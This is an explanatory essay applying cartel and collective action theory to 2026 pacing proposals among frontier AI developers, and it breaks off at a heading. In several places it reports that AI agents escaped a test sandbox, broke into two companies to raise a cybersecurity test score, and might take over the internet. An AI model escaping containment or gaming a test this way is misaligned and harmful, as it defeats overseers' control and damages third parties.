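# Collective action and cartel theory applied to restraint among AI developers

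## What restraint among AI developers means and who has proposed it

Restraint among AI developers means that the companies building the most capable AI systems either develop capabilities more slowly than they could or spend time and money meeting a safety standard. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. The plans they backed depend largely on rivals slowing down too, and so far the promises are voluntary.

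Economists have long studied two problems that bear on whether a handful of competing AI companies could keep a promise to hold back. The theory of collective action deals with groups whose members would all gain from a joint effort, but would each rather leave the effort to the others. Cartel theory deals with rival firms that agree to limit competition, usually on price or output, and must then enforce the agreement themselves.

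### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At the end of 2026 the American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) and Meta. Sources differ on which companies belong on this list. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, left Meta out of the "four biggest AI labs". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered Meta but not Musk's company. Chinese developers trail the American ones, though Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

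Cost is probably the main reason the list is so short. Axios called the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Very few firms can raise money on that scale.

### What they could agree on

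People use "slowdown" to refer to several different promises. One, usually called pacing, is to advance capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, without halting. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, likewise said on social media that he expects progress to stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". A pace limit could take the form of a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next one.

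Under a common safety standard, every developer would run the same tests, admit the same kind of auditor and fix the same kinds of fault. A company that had done this could then go as fast as it liked, so the standard would slow development only through the time, staff and computing power it used up.

Another form of restraint is a conditional promise to pause, which requires nothing of a developer until the condition is met. The condition can be a danger sign. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described OpenAI's pledge to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of the company's own risk policy, until it can build better controls. The condition can also be that rivals pause too. Anthropic's suggestion in June 2026 was closer to this. According to Fudan University's summary, it advocated a mechanism for leading laboratories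 to slow or pause training together. Any such promise is hard to apply because somebody has to decide when the condition is met. After a serious incident at OpenAI in July, several outside experts thought the company might have reached its own critical tier, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's June proposal grew out of a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. Anthropic disclosed at the time that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The worry drew news coverage after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

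A week later, on 28 July, employees of the competing companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it with 1,224 signers in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signers wrote that competitive pressure keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not promise to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

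OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz reprinted a tally from the first evening that listed 546 employee signers at Anthropic (9.8% of its employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Meta's chief scientist signed, but Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents will do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

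1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its internal work. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where antitrust law stands in the way.
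3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, according to Berkowitz's timeline. This was a surprise because he had been absent from earlier calls of this kind. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working out. Late that night David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Altman said that OpenAI did not need a law or an antitrust exemption to act on safety.

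What came next was milder than the essay. On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, listed them: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the others use. The accord has four layers of control:

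- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and can block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

All of that belongs to a common safety standard, and none of the four layers limits speed. Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

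Altman also privately took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* in The Information, which doubted that all the frontier developers would settle on one. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which turned to legislation and set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Gangwar (2026) explained in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

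### Who has slowed down

At least two developers have exercised some restraint. By 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the critical tier for hacking ability. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company can pause training and still release a model that already exists, so nobody could have inferred the pause from OpenAI's release calendar. Days after the release, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum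 speed "for much longer".

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, although it had not had an incident of its own. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical employees would move from capabilities teams to safety projects. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could be extended if the company is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Anthropic also adopted a short version of the speed limit it wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

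Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was left nearly speechless by how short Anthropic's own 14-day wait is. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for everyone would total 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. Anthropic is therefore asking the law for four to six times the wait it has taken on alone, which is about what one would expect from a company that fears being the only one to wait.

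Developers have made more progress on outside evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in METR's pilot in February and March, and every developer that signed the accord, including SpaceXAI, endorsed external auditing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned in Huamani and Chan's report that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish their commitments.

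### The prisoner's dilemma

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, was an early description of AI safety as a collective action problem. It argued that competition can push companies to spend less on safety than all of them would prefer, so responsible development may depend on companies cooperating. The simplest model of such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers, A and B, must each either hold back or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means an outcome the company prefers, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

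| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. If they had agreed to hold back and A raced anyway, A would be defecting, which means breaking an agreed or expected restraint while others keep it.

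Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's conditions for cooperation correspond to the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from joint restraint (the 3), lose less by holding back alone (the 0), gain less by racing ahead of a restrained rival (the 4), fare worse in an all-out race (the 1), and trust each other to hold back.

Real developers may not face these payoffs, and it is unclear whether a joint slowdown would raise or lower their profits. Anthropic's delay is also hard to explain with the simple model, in which no company would ever hold back alone. One explanation is that some restraint benefits the company that practices it. Mowshowitz argued in July that the labs were investing less in safety than their own interests warranted, and Amodei claims that careful practices attract recruits, which pushes other companies to copy them. Companies don't need an agreement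 for that kind of restraint. The dilemma begins when a company would lose more than it gains by delaying another week on its own, and the 14-day wait may indicate how soon that happens.

Developers meet again with each generation of models, so a defection now can bring a response that changes whether defecting is worthwhile. Suppose B answers A's defection by racing in every later period. A gains 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 2 in each later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The weight of those later losses depends on A's discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit a period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more patience. At 0.9, the first loss alone is worth 1.8 today, which outweighs the gain. At 0.3, all the future losses together are worth only about 0.86, so A does better by defecting.

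### Why cartel theory fits

A price cartel has the same structure. All its members earn more if everyone keeps prices high, but any one of them can earn even more by secretly undercutting the others. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so a cheated member cannot sue. Cartels have therefore had to find their own ways to detect and respond to cheating, and economists have a long record of which cartels succeeded.

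AI developers who agreed to restraint today would be in much the same position. They are private companies, each could win customers by secretly breaking the agreement, and no court would enforce it. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and Basu summarized its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. If Congress enacted something like Amodei's five principles, a regulator would take over part of the enforcement, which would weaken the comparison.

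Some of the conduct of 2026 looks more like tacit collusion than a cartel. In tacit collusion, rivals watch one another and hold back together without any agreement. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before it had any deal, and OpenAI promised the same day to match it.

Members of an ordinary price-fixing cartel enrich themselves at their customers' expense, while the AI developers say they want to protect the public. A good purpose doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, so the theory of how cartel agreements hold together still applies. The old suspicion of cartels also applies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful labs in one country set the limits for everyone else.

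## Whether a joint slowdown raises or lowers profits

In a price cartel, rival producers jointly sell less, which raises the price, and each makes more money on fewer sales. Members have a reason to keep the agreement because they would lose the extra profit if the cartel broke up. AI developers would have the same reason if they earned more by slowing down together. If they earned less, each would be making a sacrifice and would need a reward from something other than sales.

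A joint slowdown holds back improvement rather than supply, so it does not create scarcity in the usual way. Developers who train new models less often can keep selling the old ones to anyone who wants them, and they may even sell more, because chips that would have trained the next model can serve customers. Firms have jointly held back quality before, as car makers did with emissions technology, and in such a case much of the gain comes from not having to spend money on outdoing each other.

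Prices might still rise a little, since fewer new model versions would presumably mean fewer of the price cuts that come with them. Those cuts and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But that is only about 3.5% of the quarter's $17 billion, and a slowdown would also push prices down, because rivals catch up when the leading models stand still, and customers who see little difference between models choose the cheapest.

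### Four items in the account

With the price effect this small, four other things mostly decide whether a joint slowdown pays:

- **Training costs saved (C).** Developers spend less on computing power and staff for the next generation.
- **Revenue delayed (G).** Better models would have brought in new customers and new uses, and that income now comes later. The cost of serving those customers comes off this figure.
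- **Customers lost to outsiders (L).** Companies that did not join the slowdown improve their models and win business from those that did.
- **Expected loss from disaster avoided (pΠ).** Here Π is the profit from racing, and p is the chance that racing leads to a disaster that wipes this profit out.

If slowing down removes the danger completely, it pays a developer when C + pΠ is larger than G + L.

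### Why a race can waste money

Around 1980 several economists modelled research as a race for a patent, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research at the start, and a firm that pays more is likely to succeed sooner. Suppose there are two firms with yearly success rates h₁ and h₂, a prize worth V, and a yearly rate r at which both discount future money. The value today of firm 1's chance at the prize, before subtracting its research spending, is

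V × h₁ / (h₁ + h₂ + r).

When firm 1 spends a little more, h₁ and this value both rise, but most of the increase may come at firm 2's expense. The two firms together gain only because the prize arrives sooner. The share of firm 1's gain that comes from firm 2 is h₂ / (h₂ + r), which is five-sixths if firm 2's success rate is 50% a year and the discount rate is 10%. Firm 2 has the same incentive, so both spend more than they would if they pooled their profits, and both would earn more if they slowed down together.

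In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins, which is closer to how AI developers pay for staff and computing power. With this change, each firm spends more when more rivals enter, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, showed that competition to be first can drive up research spending until it uses up the profit from winning.

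All of this holds only if the prize has a fixed size and goes to one winner. But several AI developers sell comparable models at once, and a better generation of models can do work that customers could not buy before, so the company that finishes second may still earn more than it did before the race. In their model of an AI race, Fudenberg and Koh assume that joint progress raises profits.

The prediction can also fail when rivals copy each other. A firm whose discoveries leak out captures only part of their value, so firms may do less research than would maximize their joint profits. This could plausibly happen in AI, because most of the cost of a new model goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that a competitor who learned this from the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

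### A worked example

Suppose two developers each spend 10 on racing. They can both race or both pause, and nobody cheats.

| | Profit of each if both race | Profit of each if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue is 50 each either way | 40 | 50 |
| Joint progress adds 15 to each firm's revenue | 55 | 50 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that racing destroys all profit | 49.5 | 50 |
| Joint progress adds 15, there is no disaster risk, and outsiders take 5 from each firm that pauses | 55 | 45 |

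In the first row, the patent race, racing only moves customers between firms, so a pause saves each firm 10. In the second row, racing brings each firm 15 and costs it 10, so a pause lowers each firm's profit by 5. If racing also carries a risk of disaster, the pause becomes profitable again once that risk exceeds 5/55, or about 9%.

That threshold depends on how much business outsiders take and how much of the danger a pause removes. If outsiders take 5 from each pausing firm, the danger has to exceed 18% before a pause raises profits. If a pause halves the danger instead of removing it, and outsiders take no customers, the threshold is about 17%.

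### What the developers' accounts suggest

The growth in revenue looks more like the second row than the first. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). By July the two companies had roughly $100 billion in combined annualized revenue, according to Brookhart, Huang and Patel's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026). Both companies grew severalfold, whereas in a contest over a fixed prize Anthropic's gain would have been OpenAI's loss. Some of that growth would have come without better models, as businesses learned to use the ones already on sale, and the revenue figures don't show how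 much.

The possible savings are also large. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a lower figure of $8.9 billion for all computing, with less than a third of it for customers, which would put research nearer $6 billion. Research takes most of the computing budget in both accounts.

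Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. This rough calculation assumes, as an extreme case, that all of that growth depended on better models and that a pause would have saved the entire research computing bill. Serving customers costs Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so a one-quarter pause would have lost it about $4.6 billion. On Kahn's figure, the pause would have saved about $4.9 billion, so the company would have roughly broken even. If the pause had lasted two quarters, and revenue would otherwise have kept growing by the same amount each quarter, the loss would have been about $13.8 billion against savings of $9.7 billion. The savings grow in proportion to the length of the pause, but the lost revenue grows faster because each missed improvement would have kept earning.

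The savings in that calculation are probably too high. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Kahn noted that the company owes much of the money however little its customers use. Pausing only the big training runs would also save little. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

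OpenAI's experience also suggests that developers may spend what they save by slowing down. OpenAI moved the resources freed by its August training pause to safety work, and its spending accelerated in the second half of the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

Anthropic's one real chance to save money through a pause is during a shortage of computing power. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company ran short in the third quarter and took a $5 billion charge for hardware it had to buy at a premium. If a pause had freed chips from research during that shortage, Anthropic could have used them to serve customers in place of the expensive hardware. The savings would shrink as Anthropic's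 cheaper long-term capacity comes online.

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its fixed costs are large, so a slowdown that sent even a modest share of those customers to a developer outside the agreement would be dangerous for the company.

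OpenAI has more to gain than Anthropic from spending less. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). But it depends on investors to cover its losses, and they are paying for growth. Anthropic can probably wait more comfortably, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

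### How much the risk of disaster matters

A disaster would cost a developer all of its future profits, so a small reduction in that risk can be worth more than a few quarters of lost revenue. Before the share sale, press reports put Anthropic's target valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, cutting the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $15 billion. The two-quarter pause above had a net cost of about $4 billion, so it would pay for itself if it cut that chance by about 0.3 percentage points.

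That assumes the company catches up afterwards. If a six-month pause delays everything it will ever earn by six months, the cost is far higher. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the delay takes about 5% off the company's value, or $77 billion. The pause saves $9.7 billion on research, so to break even it would have to cut the chance of ruin by about 4.5 percentage points. Whether developers could catch up is one of the most important unknowns, and it depends partly on whether they keep accumulating chips and ideas during the pause.

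The developers take the danger seriously enough to mention it to investors. Basu reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus. A much smaller disaster could also ruin a developer, for instance if its agents attacked a hospital system and governments then banned its models.

Profit is a poor measure of the largest dangers. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and human extinction count the same in its accounts. Anthropic's directors may consider more than profit because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. The duty allows directors to accept a slowdown that costs stockholders money, but doesn't require them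 to.

A slowdown of a few months might lower the developers' combined profits only slightly, or even raise them. A longer one would probably lower them unless it made ruin noticeably less likely. Developers can't count on the higher prices that cartel members get, so whether they expect to gain from a slowdown depends largely on how dangerous each of them believes racing to be.

### A common safety standard

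A safety standard adds costs instead of removing them, because every developer has to pay for tests, auditors and repairs. If a cost rises with each sale, companies can pass some of it on to customers. A fixed cost, such as a team of evaluators, mostly comes out of profit.

Fixed costs hurt small companies most. If meeting the standard costs 2, a company with revenue of 50 spends 4% of it, and a company with revenue of 5 spends 40%. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) describes how a large firm may therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule hurts its rivals more.

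The large firms don't always gain. Suppose the standard drives out three companies with revenue of 5 each, and two large companies split their customers equally. Each large company gains 7.5 in revenue and pays 2 for the standard, so its profit rises only if its margin on the new revenue, before that payment, is above about 27%. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, though its margin on extra sales is likely higher because it doesn't have to repeat its research for each new customer.

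A company that already meets the standard, as Anthropic has begun to do with embedded evaluators, would have almost no extra cost. The burden on small companies depends on where the rule starts to apply. Amodei's proposal covers frontier developers, so a small company would pay nothing until it came close to the frontier. It would then pay the full fixed cost with less revenue than the leaders have.

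### Whether slowing down entrenches the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he considers the current leader, and can be revised whenever they get in the company's way. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but observed that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. (Altman did postpone OpenAI's, saying the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions".) Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

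The four items in the account show how a leader could benefit. If everybody slows down equally, the leader saves the money it would have spent defending its position, and no participant overtakes it. This would help a company whose lead is insecure. Deutscher noted that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Customers, however, would get worse products than they would without the slowdown. Four consumers made roughly this complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not allege that the companies' safety concerns were fake.

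The main reply is that a speed limit at the frontier restricts the leader first. Companies behind it can keep advancing and can copy much of what the leader has learned at lower cost, so the limit narrows the lead that critics say it protects. Anthropic also must keep growing to pay its bills, so it is not clear that a slow market with fixed shares would suit it.

This reply doesn't work for every proposal. The critics have a much stronger case if a limit also binds the companies that are catching up, because it then keeps the leader ahead. They also have a stronger case against testing and auditing rules that copy what Anthropic already does. Even in these cases, a rule can help the leader and still make AI safer. Karpf himself called Amodei's three steps potentially good ideas. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself and wanted the government to handle enforcement.

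## Olson's argument about groups, and the private rewards that hold them together

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational members of a group often won't act together even when they all want the same thing. If a benefit reaches everyone in the group, a member who helps to produce it bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only a fraction of the gain. Olson was writing about trade unions, farm lobbies and cartels, but a lower risk of disaster also benefits everyone in a group. When one AI developer's caution prevents an accident that would have led to a ban on the whole industry, rivals that did not slow down benefit too.

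### When one member acts alone

Let V be the gain to the whole group, C the cost of producing it, and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member gains F × V, so it will pay the whole cost by itself if

F > C / V.

Suppose that a pause costs one lab $2 billion and saves the industry $6 billion in expected losses. A lab then gains from pausing alone if it holds more than one-third of the industry's stake. A lab with 40% saves itself $2.4 billion, so it pauses even if nobody else does. If five labs have equal stakes, each saves itself only $1.2 billion by pausing, which is $0.8 billion less than the pause costs, so it doesn't pause. Yet if all five paused, and each pause saved the industry the same $6 billion, every lab would spend $2 billion and save $6 billion.

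A lab's stake is whatever it stands to lose, which may differ from its market share. Google's parent company, for example, also has a search and advertising business to protect. Olson let a member's "size" depend on how much it values the shared benefit, so a company whose directors fear catastrophe more than their rivals do would count as large. Even so, none of the five American developers obviously holds more than a third of the stake. Reported valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, were fairly close.

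A lab that does act alone will stop too early. Suppose the $2 billion pause lasts a month, and a second month would save the industry $4 billion, a third $3 billion and a fourth $1 billion, at the same monthly cost. The industry as a whole gains most from a three-month pause. The lab with 40% of the stake gets $2.4 billion from the first month but only $1.6 billion from the second, which is less than the $2 billion cost, so it resumes work after one month. The smaller labs benefit from that month without contributing to it.

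Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might explain why large countries carry more than their share of NATO's costs. The large member can threaten to stop contributing unless the others help, but the threat is weak because the large member would suffer most if it stopped. Anthropic partly fit this pattern in 2026. It held back before its rivals did, but for much less time than it wants the law to require of everyone.

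### Three sizes of group

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to provide the benefit alone. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any particular member contributes, so members contribute only if they are compelled to or receive a separate reward for it. In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the benefit alone, but each can see what the others do. A handful of frontier developers, none with a dominant stake, is an intermediate group.

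Olson thought an intermediate group might succeed, but only with some coordination. A member may keep contributing because it expects the others to give up if it stops. Even a privileged group can fail for a while if several members are able to act but each waits for another to go first.

Under conditional pledges, each lab promises to pause only if all the others do, so no lab can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. But Olson objected that each member of such an arrangement could hold out for a bribe, because its refusal alone would deprive the rest of their gains.

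Olson also distinguished goods by whether newcomers leave less for existing members. He called a tax cut an inclusive good because any number of firms can benefit from it, so a lobby seeking one welcomes new members. A cartel's high price is an exclusive good, because only so many customers will pay it and one firm's extra sale is another firm's loss. A cartel wants few rivals but needs nearly all of them to take part, since a single outsider can take the members' customers.

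A slowdown in AI involves both an inclusive good, lower risk, and an exclusive one, customers. It is therefore harder to hold together than a lobby, because a developer that stays out still benefits from the lower risk and may also win business from those that slowed down.

### Whether larger groups do worse

Olson's conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" is too strong. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that as a group grows, the total amount provided falls for exclusive goods but rises for inclusive ones. Olson acknowledged only in a footnote that a member who receives something for free is better off and will usually spend part of that gain on more of the shared good.

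Suppose each member has $12 and wants total spending on the shared good to equal half of its own money plus half of what the others give. One member alone spends $6, two spend $4 each ($8 in total), and five spend $2 each ($10 in total). The total rises with group size while each member gives less. All five would be better off if they gave $6 each, so free riding gets worse even as the total goes up. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that laboratory groups of up to 100 people have also provided a shared good.

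In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) modeled competition between groups, such as rival lobbies, in which each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last. If costs rise at least as fast as the square of effort, larger groups are more likely to win, even when members have to divide the prize among themselves. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups still do better as long as enough of the prize isn't diminished by sharing. Larger groups have an advantage because spreading effort across more members lowers the total cost. With squared costs, one member who gives 10 units bears a cost of 100, while ten members who give one unit each bear a total cost of 10.

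The cost of a pause seems to rise in this way. On the rough estimate given earlier for Anthropic, the second quarter of a pause costs far more than the first. Five labs each waiting a little would cost much less than one lab waiting a long time. But sharing the wait helps only if a month of waiting at one lab can replace a month at another.

### When the least restrained developer sets the risk

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a shared good isn't always the sum of what each member contributes. Under what he called the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams compete to find a single cure.

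If the main danger comes from the most advanced model in existence, pacing follows the weakest-link rule. If four of the five labs stop, the danger will still grow as fast as the fifth lab moves. Suppose that five pauses still save the industry $30 billion, shared equally, but fewer than five save nothing.

| | A lab's gain from pausing if the other four pause | A lab's gain from pausing if another lab races |
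|---|---|---|
| Each pause lowers the risk by the same amount | −$0.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Only the least restrained lab counts | +$4 billion | −$2 billion |

Under the weakest-link rule, a lab wants to pause if it expects all the others to pause, because racing would destroy its own share of the benefit along with everyone else's. If it expects even one rival to race, it wants to race too. Universal pausing and universal racing are therefore both stable, and the labs most need confidence in one another.

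Free riding should therefore be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions of the game, moving in turn, and the results strongly confirmed this prediction. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule also explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

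The table leaves out the customers that a lone racer would win. If they are worth more than $4 billion, racing pays again and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The rule is also an approximation. A lab far behind the frontier adds nothing by pausing before it gets close, and a leader six months ahead can hold the frontier still for about six months by itself. Such a pause does some good but uses up the leader's advantage.

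Other parts of safety work differently. Any lab's agents can escape and attack outsiders, as OpenAI's did in July, so the risk of such an accident roughly adds up across labs. A published technique for controlling models is closer to a best shot, since one lab's discovery can serve all of them. Labs have the most reason to wait for someone else to do this kind of work, unless the discoverer gains something the others don't.

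### Losses that fall on everyone else

Even a perfectly united industry would hold back too little, because developers bear only part of the harm that a disaster would do. If one company owned all five labs in the earlier example, it would pause for three months but refuse a fourth, which would cost it $2 billion and save it $1 billion. If a disaster would also cost the public nine dollars for every dollar it cost the industry, the fourth month would save society $10 billion in total, but the company would still refuse it.

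Ending free riding among developers would therefore get the industry to the pause that suits the industry. To go further, somebody would have to make developers pay for more of the harm, or require the extra restraint by law, unless their directors chose to count the public's losses as their own. (The example ignores what customers lose by waiting for better models, which would count on the other side.)

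### Rewards that only contributors get

Olson's remedy for groups that fail to act was the selective incentive, a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes. In the example with five equal labs, where the effects of pauses add up, each lab's own benefit from pausing is $0.8 billion less than its cost. A private reward of $1 billion for pausing would persuade each lab to pause, whatever it expected the others to do.

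Someone has to pay for the reward, which is another collective action problem. In Olson's by-product theory, large lobbies avoid this problem because people join them for something else, and the lobbying is a by-product. A farmers' association might sell cheap insurance only to members, for instance, and spend some of the proceeds on lobbying. An organization that exists for another purpose has also already brought its members together, a step that Olson considered a serious obstacle for any new group.

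Nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers in the United States both set up safety programmes after disasters, but only the nuclear operators tied good conduct to something each company needed for itself.

### The nuclear operators' institute

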